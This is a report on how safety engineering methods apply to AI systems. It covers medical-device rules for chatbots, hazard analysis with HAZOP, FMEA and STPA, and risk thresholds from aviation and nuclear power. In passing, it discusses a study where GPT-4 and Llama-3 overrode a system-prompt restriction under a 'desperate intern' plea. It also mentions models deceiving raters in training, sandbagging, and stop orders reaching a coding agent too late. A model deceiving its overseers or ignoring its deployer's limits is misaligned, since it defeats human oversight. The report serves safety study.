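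Medical advice is outside the assistant's intended use, but it is a reasonably foreseeable use because people already ask general chatbots health questions. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. A supplier following Guide 51 would therefore include emergency questions in its risk assessment, and could not rely on a line in the terms of use to exclude them.

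The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if, among other things, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that general-purpose models usually come with a statement that they are not for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

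A disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use. The federal labelling rule, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), refers to "objective intent", which advertising, the product's design or the circumstances of its sale can show. Use for an unadvertised purpose may also show intent if the firm knows about it. The rule makes an exception where a firm merely knows that health care providers are using an authorised device in an unapproved way. The wording of that exception does not cover a writing assistant that was never an authorised device. Records of users' medical questions could therefore count as evidence against the supplier, though the rule does not specify how much weight to give them.

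Software that supports clinical decisions has a separate exclusion from the device definition. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four criteria:

- It does not process medical images or certain signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

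The woman using the writing assistant is not a health professional, so the assistant's supplier cannot rely on the exclusion. This does not by itself make the assistant a device, because that still depends on the supplier's intent.

The same issue arises more sharply with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, stating that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that it is a medical device anyway. People will foreseeably use it to investigate symptoms, and the article treats a lack of safeguards against this as part of the product's design, and therefore as evidence of intent.

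That argument is weaker for the writing assistant, which has no health branding and does not invite people to upload medical records. If missing safeguards were enough to show intent, nearly every general chatbot would be a medical device, which is a reason to doubt that the FDA would go so far. A narrower approach looks at what a system does in practice. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues for applying this approach to language models that provide therapy-like functions, whatever their makers call them.

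### Testing whether instructions can hold the boundary

A supplier might try to avoid the problem by instructing the model not to give medical directions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested a form of this approach on May and October 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, used in a doctor's office. It had to support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and it was not allowed to give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency. The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, followed by help with one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid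 overdose. Finally, they tried a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do.

They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model for each kind of request. They then repeated the procedure with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of final responses that resembled the output of a medical device.

| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
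|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instructions worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies, even without a trick. Adding the examples did not change the overall emergency rates. Llama-3 sometimes began a specific recommendation on preventive care, then replaced it with a refusal.

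Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although some, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, were appropriate only for trained clinicians to carry out. That judgement looks generous, because their list of selected recommendations includes Llama-3's suggestion to give aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin does not reverse, and for a stroke, where it can be dangerous if the cause is bleeding.

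The study is good evidence that a written instruction did not reliably confine these two models. It is weaker evidence about current models, and it did not test other ways of prompting or restricting a model. It also measured whether the output looked like a device's, not whether the FDA would legally treat the model as a device.

The researchers used the FDA's 2022 guidance, under which time-critical decision making could make software fail the third criterion. The 2026 guidance removed the reference to time-critical decision making, as National Law Review reports. The FDA also intends not to enforce device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event remains under FDA oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*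 (2026). Some of the study's responses might therefore be classified differently today.

A more basic problem is that keeping to the boundary may be more dangerous than crossing it. If the assistant tells the woman that it only helps with writing, it may delay emergency care for her father. A better answer would tell her to call an ambulance and to use her father's adrenaline injector if he has one. Weissman and colleagues point out that such instructions meet the FDA's criteria for a device even though they are well-established first aid for bystanders. The FDA has no category for AI intended for bystanders.

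The supplier of the writing assistant should treat emergencies as a foreseeable misuse and plan a response to them. It could have clinicians approve a small set of first-aid answers, test that the assistant gives them however the request is worded, and have the assistant decline to go beyond them. Some legal uncertainty would remain, because a planned medical answer is evidence of what the supplier intends. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by stating that basic emergency directions do not turn a general product into a medical device.

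The FDA is considering a broader change for products that do seek authorisation. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Under the paper's proposals, expectations would depend on how clinically significant a device's task is and how independently the device acts. The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, 2026).

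This is a partial answer to the bounded-context argument. Nobody licenses a doctor separately for each question a patient might ask, and a regulator could likewise assess a model's competence across a field of medicine. The comparison assumes that competence carries over from the tested tasks to similar untested ones, which a developer would have to demonstrate for a model. The proposal is not yet policy, and it drew hundreds of comments from patients, health providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

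### A bounded function in a car

Extending safety standards to AI is easier for carmakers because an AI component in a car often has one narrow job. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, aims to reduce the risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It lacks specific guidance on AI models, whose behaviour depends on training data and is hard to inspect. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification on AI safety in road vehicles, provides that guidance and is used alongside ISO 26262.

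ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the models in it. Engineers derive safety requirements for the whole function, then assign some of them to the AI system. If the AI system cannot meet these, perhaps because suitable training data are scarce, the engineers return to the vehicle design and change the requirements or restrict the operating conditions.

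In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) applied this process to a model that estimates the percentage of charge remaining in a car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, and in the worst case the battery overheats uncontrollably or releases gas into the passenger compartment.

The design pairs the AI model with a simpler monitor that contains no AI. The monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the model's estimate when it falls outside a safe range. Engineers can then place many of the strictest safety requirements on the monitor, which they know how to build and test. If the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure, the AI model has to meet some safety requirements itself.

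Skoglund and colleagues started from the failures that ISO 26262 lists for ordinary sensors, such as a reading that gets stuck, drifts by a fixed amount or swings back and forth. They assigned each failure to the monitor, the AI model or both. For failures assigned to the model, they added checks on whether the training data were representative and remained valid as the car was used. They also ran fault injection experiments, disturbing the sensor inputs to see how the model's estimates failed.

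The case study shows that assessors can apply the combined standards to a real type of component, but it does not measure whether cars become safer. The extension works on paper because engineers can measure a battery's true charge, know which direction of error is most dangerous and build a simple device to intervene. None of these conditions holds for a writing assistant's answer to an open question. There is no comparable measurement to distinguish a harmful paragraph from a helpful one, and the filter that checks the paragraph is often another AI model that can also fail.

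Some of the method can still transfer. If a hospital uses a language model to propose drug doses, a conventional program can reject any dose above a fixed maximum. The program will not catch the wrong drug or a dose that is too low, so the hospital needs other checks. Engineers can follow the battery example by listing the failures the monitor cannot catch and making someone responsible for each.

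### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, organisations determine their role in relation to an AI system. The roles include AI producers, which develop systems, AI providers, which supply products or services, and AI customers, which use them. For example, one company trains a model, a second sells a writing assistant based on it, and a law firm uses the assistant. The second company chose the use but did not build the model, so neither it nor the first company has full knowledge of both the model and its use.

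Large companies often hold several of these roles. Ziosi and colleagues cite Microsoft and Google as firms that are both producers and providers. When the roles belong to separate companies, the provider has a commercial reason to demand test results and warnings from the producer, and a contract can set out who does what. Within one firm, two teams with a shared launch date may pass on this information in an informal conversation, and each may assume that the other has checked how the model behaves in an emergency.

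A customer can also become something of a producer. The law firm does so if it fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on its own letters, because this changes the model's weights. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, warn that fine-tuning makes earlier proofs and validation of a model obsolete, because it changes the behaviour they examined. The developer's test results may still suggest where to look for problems, but the law firm needs new tests of the fine-tuned model.

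US labelling law offers one rule for dividing duties. Under its regulation on intended uses, a seller that intends an article for different uses than its supplier did must provide adequate labelling for those uses. By the same logic, a start-up that turns a general model into a tool for assessing chest pain should be responsible for that choice. This is fair up to a point, since the start-up chose the use and the developer may not know about it.

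Health providers have pressed for technology companies to take more responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing providers told the FDA that the makers of these devices are best equipped to evaluate their safety and performance. Doctors have an interest in this outcome because it would reduce their exposure to blame, but they are right that a clinic cannot evaluate a model as thoroughly as its maker. Their position does not settle how to divide the work when the device company has licensed its model from someone else.

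Many medical devices with generative AI use foundation models from other companies, and those companies differ in how much they disclose (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A deployer can test a model's answers on its own tasks, but it usually cannot inspect the training data. It may therefore be unable to tell whether a model does well on a public medical test because it is competent or because the questions were in its training data. It also cannot easily discover hidden behaviours that its tests do not trigger, or dangerous abilities that it has neither the experts nor the permission to test for.

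The developer, in turn, does not know how tired a clinic's nurses are, which languages its patients speak or whether anyone checks the model's advice before acting on it. If each company does the assessments it is better placed to do, as Barrett and colleagues propose, the developer also has to state the conditions under which its results hold, and the deployer has to check that its product meets them. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list the components a system depends on or the duties at each point where they join, although some organisations have proposed a list of components called an AI "bill of materials".

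Such a list would have to stay current, because a developer can update a hosted model after the deployer has finished its assessment. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility that device makers should monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. A device maker could run a fixed set of medical questions each week and compare the answers, but it would still need the developer to tell it what had changed, ideally before the change reached patients.

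## Finding hazards

Once a company has set the scope of an assessment, it has to work out what could go wrong. Engineers in the chemical, aviation and car industries use structured techniques in which a team goes through the design in a fixed order, so the list of hazards depends less on what happens to come to mind. AI companies have mostly worked less formally. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reported that developers' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

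Three established methods for finding hazards are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). To see how they differ, suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant built on a general-purpose model. It looks up orders, reads the shop's refund policy and can issue refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval.

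### HAZOP

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes HAZOP as a team brainstorming technique from the 1960s that uses standard guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". The team takes one part of a design, states what it should do and applies each guide word to that function. Suppose a pipe should carry ten litres of cooling water a minute to a chemical reactor. "No flow" could mean a failed pump, and "more flow" could mean a valve stuck open. For each deviation, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), divides a study into four stages: definition, preparation, examination sessions, and documentation and follow-up.

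The shop could apply the same words to a refund. "No refund" means a customer doesn't get money the shop owes, "more" means an overpayment, and "reverse" means the assistant charges the customer again. This works because a refund has a clear design intent, which is to send the right amount to the right person once. A reply to an angry customer has no such intent. The team could discuss "more sympathy", but nobody has specified how much is correct, so it is hard to say what counts as a deviation.

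Some researchers have changed the guide words to suit AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a 90-minute exercise in which participants look for unrecorded objections, without automated help, using the words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". These words seem better suited to a safety argument than to a physical process. For example, "assumed" might lead the shop to ask whether anyone has checked that staff read the fraud alerts.

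### FMEA

FMEA dates from military engineering in the 1940s. Analysts break a product or process into parts and consider how each part could fail. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual steps:

1. List the functions of the system.
2. List the ways each function could fail, called failure modes.
3. Find the causes of each failure mode.
4. Work out its effects on the part and on the whole system.
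5. Score its severity, its likelihood of occurring and the difficulty of detecting it, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number.
6. Propose actions to reduce the risk.

Each score commonly runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, so a failure that is very hard to detect gets a high detection score. Part of the shop's analysis might look like this (the scores are invented).

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
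|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the customer's identity | Accepts a thief who has a customer's password | The thief takes refunds and sees private details | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Calculate the refund | Leaves out the delivery charge | The customer receives a few dollars too little | 4 | 9 | 4 | 144 |
| Look up the order | Opens another customer's order | The assistant refunds the wrong item and reveals private details | 7 | 2 | 5 | 70 |
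| Send the refund | The payment system rejects the request | The customer waits until staff try again | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

The stolen account and the missing delivery charge both have a priority number of 144, but most shops would want to deal with the stolen accounts first. Customers will soon complain about the delivery charge, and the shop can repay them. A thief could empty several accounts before anyone notices, and the shop cannot make a customer's home address private again.

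The priority number is unreliable because the scores are ranks, not measured quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The intervals can also differ between scales. Moving from rank 1 to rank 2 on either the frequency scale or the detection scale doubles the priority number. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy, reproduces scales on which that move doubles the frequency of a failure, from 0.01% to 0.02%, but raises the chance of missing the failure twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%.

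This problem is worse for rare catastrophes. A failure with the highest severity, the lowest occurrence and the highest detection score gets 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, which is less than the missing delivery charge. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example FMEA entry for a model that learns to deceive the people who rate its answers during training. It describes the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the failure is extremely critical. That judgement is reasonable, but the total might not reflect it, since scores of 10, 2 and 10 would give 200 out of a possible 1,000. A company can guard against this by reviewing every high-severity failure regardless of its total.

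FMEA also depends on the list of functions in the first step. Thomas points out in *STPA Introduction* (2024) that breaking a system into functions doesn't help analysts notice a function that is missing, or one that is unsafe as designed. If the shop has no way to suspend all refunds during a fraud attack, the table will have no row for that missing function.

### STPA

STPA is a four-step method that starts from the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed".

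The analysts first define the losses, the hazards and the system's boundary. For the shop, the losses might be of money, customer privacy and customer trust. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "the shop has paid a refund it does not owe". ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines a hazard more broadly, as any potential source of harm.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure. A controller is a person, team or program that gives instructions and receives feedback about what happened. At the shop, a manager sets the refund rules for the assistant, and the assistant sends instructions to the payment system. Payment confirmations go back to the assistant, while sales reports and complaints go to the manager.

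The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are instructions that would create a hazard in a particular situation. A teaching example from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) is a computer closing a chemical reactor's water valve while the catalyst valve is open. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists the ways an instruction can be unsafe, and an analyst can check the assistant's instruction to issue a refund against that list.

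| How the instruction is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The assistant refuses a valid claim because the customer describes the fault in unusual words |
| The controller gives it | The assistant refunds a coat that the customer has kept |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The assistant pays before the warehouse has checked the returned parcel |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The assistant refunds one item from a three-item return and then closes the case |

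Finally, the analysts describe loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe instruction might occur. Suppose the payment system takes up to ten minutes to confirm a refund on busy days, and the assistant requests the refund again if it gets no confirmation within one minute. The payment system accepts the second request because customers sometimes return two identical items. The shop therefore pays twice, even though the assistant and the payment system both worked as designed. The shop could prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject repeated numbers.

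An analyst using FMEA might also think of a double refund, but would probably look for a fault in the function that sends the money, and there isn't one. STPA directs the analyst to the delay between the two systems. It also covers the manager's decisions, so the analyst can ask what happens if the manager suspends refunds too late or can't suspend them.

But analysts using STPA could easily overlook the missing delivery charge if their diagram shows the assistant as a single box. An FMEA table prompts them to examine each step of the calculation. STPA also produces no scores, so the shop still has to decide what to fix first. The two methods are useful together, with STPA for the connections and FMEA for the detailed steps.

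### Trials on image generators

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on text-to-image systems, which generate pictures from written prompts. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such systems. The lead researcher then did three FMEA and three STPA analyses, each taking about 10 to 12 hours.

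| Part of the process | What it covered | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Filtering images and text to make a training dataset | 22 | 22 |
| Product integration | Combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A filmmaker generating images for a client's storyboard | 11 | 9 |

The researchers did not try to make any of the lists complete, so the similar counts don't show that the methods are equally thorough. But both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that particular social groups use. An image generator trained on the remaining data could then serve artists from those groups poorly. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem discussed before.

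STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might not tell the product team what to filter until it is too late to build the filter. Testing the finished model might reveal the harmful pictures that resulted, but it wouldn't reveal this cause.

The study shows that people can find plausible hazards without detailed knowledge of a model, but not how many they missed or whether the methods work better than an ordinary discussion of the same length. The researchers checked their findings against published work, but could not check whether the predicted failures would happen. Some of them had training or industry experience in the methods, but none had ten years in safety engineering. They did not analyse the image model's internal structure, because it was hard to divide into components or controllers.

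### PHASE

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned this work into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They applied STPA to a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that controls insulin doses, and an image generator that artists use for storyboards. PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes how analysts carry them out.

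Analysts count social harms, such as loss of privacy or diversity, as losses, along with injuries and poor performance. They draw the system boundary around a process that people can influence, such as preparing data or publishing a picture. A boundary around the model is less useful because developers choose the data and design but do not directly choose what the model learns. For an image generator with many possible uses, Rismani and colleagues drew the boundary around producing one kind of output, a storyboard for a video. They considered "use of the demo" too vague a boundary because it didn't make clear who could control a hazard.

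Analysts can give the same component different roles in the control diagram. A sepsis alarm advises a doctor who is free to ignore it, but it effectively controls the doctor if the hospital requires staff to follow it. The shop's assistant could change roles in the same way. If staff have to approve every refund it recommends, their approval provides little protection.

The search for unsafe control actions needs few changes, although the social setting often determines whether an action is unsafe. The main new loss scenario is a change in the system's abilities. Retraining, an update or a new use can leave the safeguards out of date. If the shop's supplier replaces the model with one that is better at interpreting vague requests, the new model may issue refunds where the old one would have referred the request to a person, even though the shop's rules haven't changed.

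PHASE makes STPA easier to apply to AI, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers refined the guideline after a pilot with students in a graduate course. A pilot like this is a better test of whether people can follow the instructions than of whether they find the right hazards. None of the three main cases involved an AI agent that carries out varied tasks on its own. The results also depend on the analysts' choices and values. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts study the same system and compare the hazards they find.

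### Trials on language-model agents

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied an adapted form of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent could list and change events and send emails. In their example, a user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues.

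Doshi and colleagues identified what the user and the user's coworkers valued, then worked out which actions could cause a loss. They therefore required that emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and that the agent promptly tell everyone invited when an event changes. They turned these requirements into precise rules about where data may go and which action must follow another. A separate program would enforce the rules, so safety would not depend on the model following its instructions.

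In a mathematical model of the agent and its tools, the checking software quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the rules were absent. With the rules in place, it found none among the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is strong evidence about the model, but a real system would also need reliable labels showing which data are private. A shop could use the same approach to block any refund issued before a return is confirmed.

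Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Using STPA, they found that a correct order to stop the agent could come too late if a warning waited in a queue or the decision needed several approvals. They also used a related method to examine how safeguards can weaken without any part failing. For example, the number of code changes may grow while reviewers' time stays the same, so each change gets less attention.

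Carlucci and colleagues did not rank these hazards or estimate their likelihood, because the necessary data were not public. They also did not confirm that the hazards occur in practice, and they expected that other analysts would have produced a different list. Their results are best treated as a list of possible hazards for a real company to check.

Cost may discourage companies from using these methods. Mylius, who also tried STPA on a language-model agent, cites a Google project on service reliability in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The project did not concern frontier AI, but it suggests that a small trial is affordable. Mylius recommends that an AI company assign one or two people to a single threat, compare their findings with the company's existing list of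 hazards and record the cost. This would provide evidence that the published trials lack.

Language models can also help find hazards. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four models to suggest failure modes for radiotherapy planning software, because FMEA is slow and relies heavily on experts. Using models this way introduces hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a hazard-analysis tool based on a language model and identified unrecorded requests to the model, results from different model versions mixed together, and a report sent out while the tool still had unresolved errors.

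### Whether the methods need a bounded design

A common objection is that these methods were made for systems with fixed parts and known purposes, and a frontier model has neither. Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this, noting that frontier AI's complexity and generality strain methods made for bounded, predictable systems. Carlucci and colleagues set aside HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent, and FMEA because it deals mainly with individual components.

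Supporters of STPA reply that it was developed to analyze interactions, so analysts can treat the model as one controller without examining its internals. They can study the instructions it gives, the feedback it receives and the people around it. This is a good answer for the refund assistant, because the shop can list the assistant's tools and decide when each one would be dangerous to use, even if it can't explain every calculation inside the model.

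The answer is weaker for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because "run a command" is a single control action that could be unsafe in a practically unlimited number of situations. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent partly because the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes precise safety requirements hard to write. STPA still needs a boundary, but the boundary can surround a product or workplace instead of the model's internal parts.

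STPA also includes the controller's process model, which is its picture of the situation. In a simple program, engineers can inspect this and see, for example, that a thermostat has recorded the wrong temperature. With a language model, they usually have to infer it from behaviour, so a statement such as "the assistant wrongly believes that the parcel has arrived" is a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

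All three methods can therefore be used for AI, with changes. HAZOP and FMEA suit the defined steps around a model, such as filtering training data or sending a payment. STPA can cover more of a deployed system, including its staff and suppliers. A developer assessing a model before anyone has decided how to use it needs another way to start looking for hazards.

### Hazards without precedent

Many teams start with a taxonomy, a list of risks sorted into categories. It helps them remember hazards that others have found and gives different departments a common vocabulary. Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies for these reasons in a 2023 review, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, but warn that they can seem complete when the data to support them are missing. The shop could fill in every heading, including fraud, privacy and discrimination, and still overlook the double refund.

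Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, record harm that has already occurred, so they can help check whether a hazard is realistic. However, Ziosi and colleagues note that many rely on voluntary reports and may favour events that attracted publicity over those that were most likely or most severe. For example, a database will probably include a chatbot that insulted a celebrity but may omit one that underpaid thousands of customers by three dollars each. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that a hazard is rare, and databases cannot include kinds of accident that have not happened yet.

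Analysts can look for new hazards by working backwards from a serious outcome. In a fishbone diagram, they write the outcome at the head of a fish and add possible causes as its bones. Koessler and Schuett consider this method useful when uncertainty is high, but poorly suited to causes that reinforce one another, such as competition that leads each company to shorten its safety tests. Scenario exercises can cover those interactions better because participants can follow several companies' decisions over time. Red-teaming may also reveal hazards that nobody identified in discussion.

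No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. A company can still record which methods it used, what it assumed and which areas it did not examine, then repeat the search when the model or its use changes. These records help outsiders find gaps and keep readers from mistaking a missing entry in the risk register, the company's record of identified risks, for evidence of safety.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

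A developer that doesn't yet know how customers will use a model can start by looking for hazards in the model's capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software. Ziosi and colleagues describe propensities and affordances as two further sources of risk that regulators increasingly emphasise. Propensities are what a model tends to do, such as invent facts. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet, spend money or act without approval.

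The refund assistant's ability to write a convincing message is a capability, a tendency to give in to persistent customers is a propensity, and permission to pay out $200 is an affordance. If the shop removes that permission, a persistent customer can still get a promise of a refund, but not the money. A test of the model's capabilities would give the same result before and after, because the model has not changed.

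According to Ziosi and colleagues, many companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and some propensities, such as sandbagging in tests. They give less systematic coverage to affordances and the setting in which people use the model. This leaves out some of the risks that are easiest to reduce, because a company can often restrict a tool in an afternoon, while retraining a model may take weeks. STPA can help because its control diagram shows which tools a model can operate and who can remove them.

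## Estimating risk and deciding how much is acceptable

Once a company has listed its product's hazards, it needs an estimate of each risk and criteria for judging which ones matter most and whether the product is safe enough to sell. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have set numerical values for some of these criteria. Developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, or compare a new model's risk with that of tools people already have.

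### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects. The table shows the limits in *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on aircraft systems.

| Class of failure | Effect | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight-hours |
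| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight-hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight-hours |

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, such as losing all control of the tail, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one can account for only a hundredth of that rate.

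Engineers calculate such a figure from the failure rates of parts. They can't confirm it by flying, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one leak can disable both pumps, so engineers also have to look for common causes of failure.

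The FAA treats these numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. Designers have to assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it is, and make sure that its failure alone would not be catastrophic. When software is too complex to test in every possible state, engineers can use "development assurance", a process for writing and checking requirements and designs that is more rigorous where a failure would be worse. A language model's mistakes are more like design errors than like parts wearing out, and even in aviation, engineers control design errors largely through the quality of the development process.

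Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels for each risk. A risk above the upper level is unacceptable, and inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements when a risk is below the lower level. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, the levels for an individual's risk of death from accidents are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the same figures "per plant-year", but ONR applies them to the yearly risk to one person. ONR's levels for accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

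These levels help inspectors decide where to concentrate, but they have no legal status. The legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Safety engineers usually call this duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British law, an operator has to keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives no formula for "grossly", but for high risks the regulator starts from a factor of 10. If a new valve would prevent £1 million worth of expected harm, the operator of a high-risk plant would probably have to fit it if it cost £8 million, but might be able to argue against it at £12 million. The duty applies even when the risk is already below the lower level.

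In practice, ONR starts with "relevant good practice", meaning measures it recognises as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. An operator that follows established practice for an ordinary hazard often does not need to compare costs and benefits in detail.

This makes ALARP easier to transfer to frontier AI than a numerical limit. A developer could list the safeguards that other companies use and justify each one it left out. For example, it might have to explain why it did not add a second filter for questions about viruses, if it would cost little and rarely block legitimate researchers. However, good practice in AI changes within months, and developers largely decide for themselves what counts as good. Koessler and colleagues also report complaints from other industries that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. Vagueness is a serious problem if no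 independent inspector can challenge the company's judgement.

European railways use a different rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues describe it as requiring that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. A railway can apply it without deciding how many deaths are acceptable, as long as it knows how safe the old system was.

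GAMAB works less well for AI than for trains. A new train replaces an old one on the same route, but earlier AI models often remain available after a new one is released, and the new one may do things that no earlier model could. A developer could still apply the rule to a narrow replacement, such as a new version of a medical chatbot that answers the same questions for the same patients.

### The data behind the limits

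Even established limits are partly a matter of judgement. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly copy limits from other industries or countries, although some look at the risks people already accept, such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits. Many set the limit for an individual's risk of death at 1 in a million a year. Limits for disasters vary much more. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

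Estimates of the risk itself have a firmer basis, because airlines fly similar aircraft for millions of hours and engineers can count how often parts fail. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for many conditions, such as a cargo fire in 4 out of every 100 million flights. Where it has no accepted figure, as for air colder than −70°C, a manufacturer has to justify its own or assume that the condition will occur.

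A frontier developer that followed this rule would have to assume that someone will try to misuse a dangerous capability, unless it had evidence otherwise. That seems a reasonable starting point for a widely available model, but it provides no estimate of how many people will try or succeed.

Aviation and nuclear regulators also leave deliberate attacks out of these calculations. The FAA excludes sabotage from the outside events that manufacturers must consider, and ONR does not use its numerical framework for security. An "intelligent adversary" can plan around defences, so ONR judges the threat qualitatively, using the government's assessment of likely attackers, the attractiveness and vulnerability of targets, and the possible consequences. Many of the severe risks in frontier safety frameworks involve such adversaries, which weakens the argument that AI should use numerical limits because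 they succeeded in aviation.

### A worked estimate

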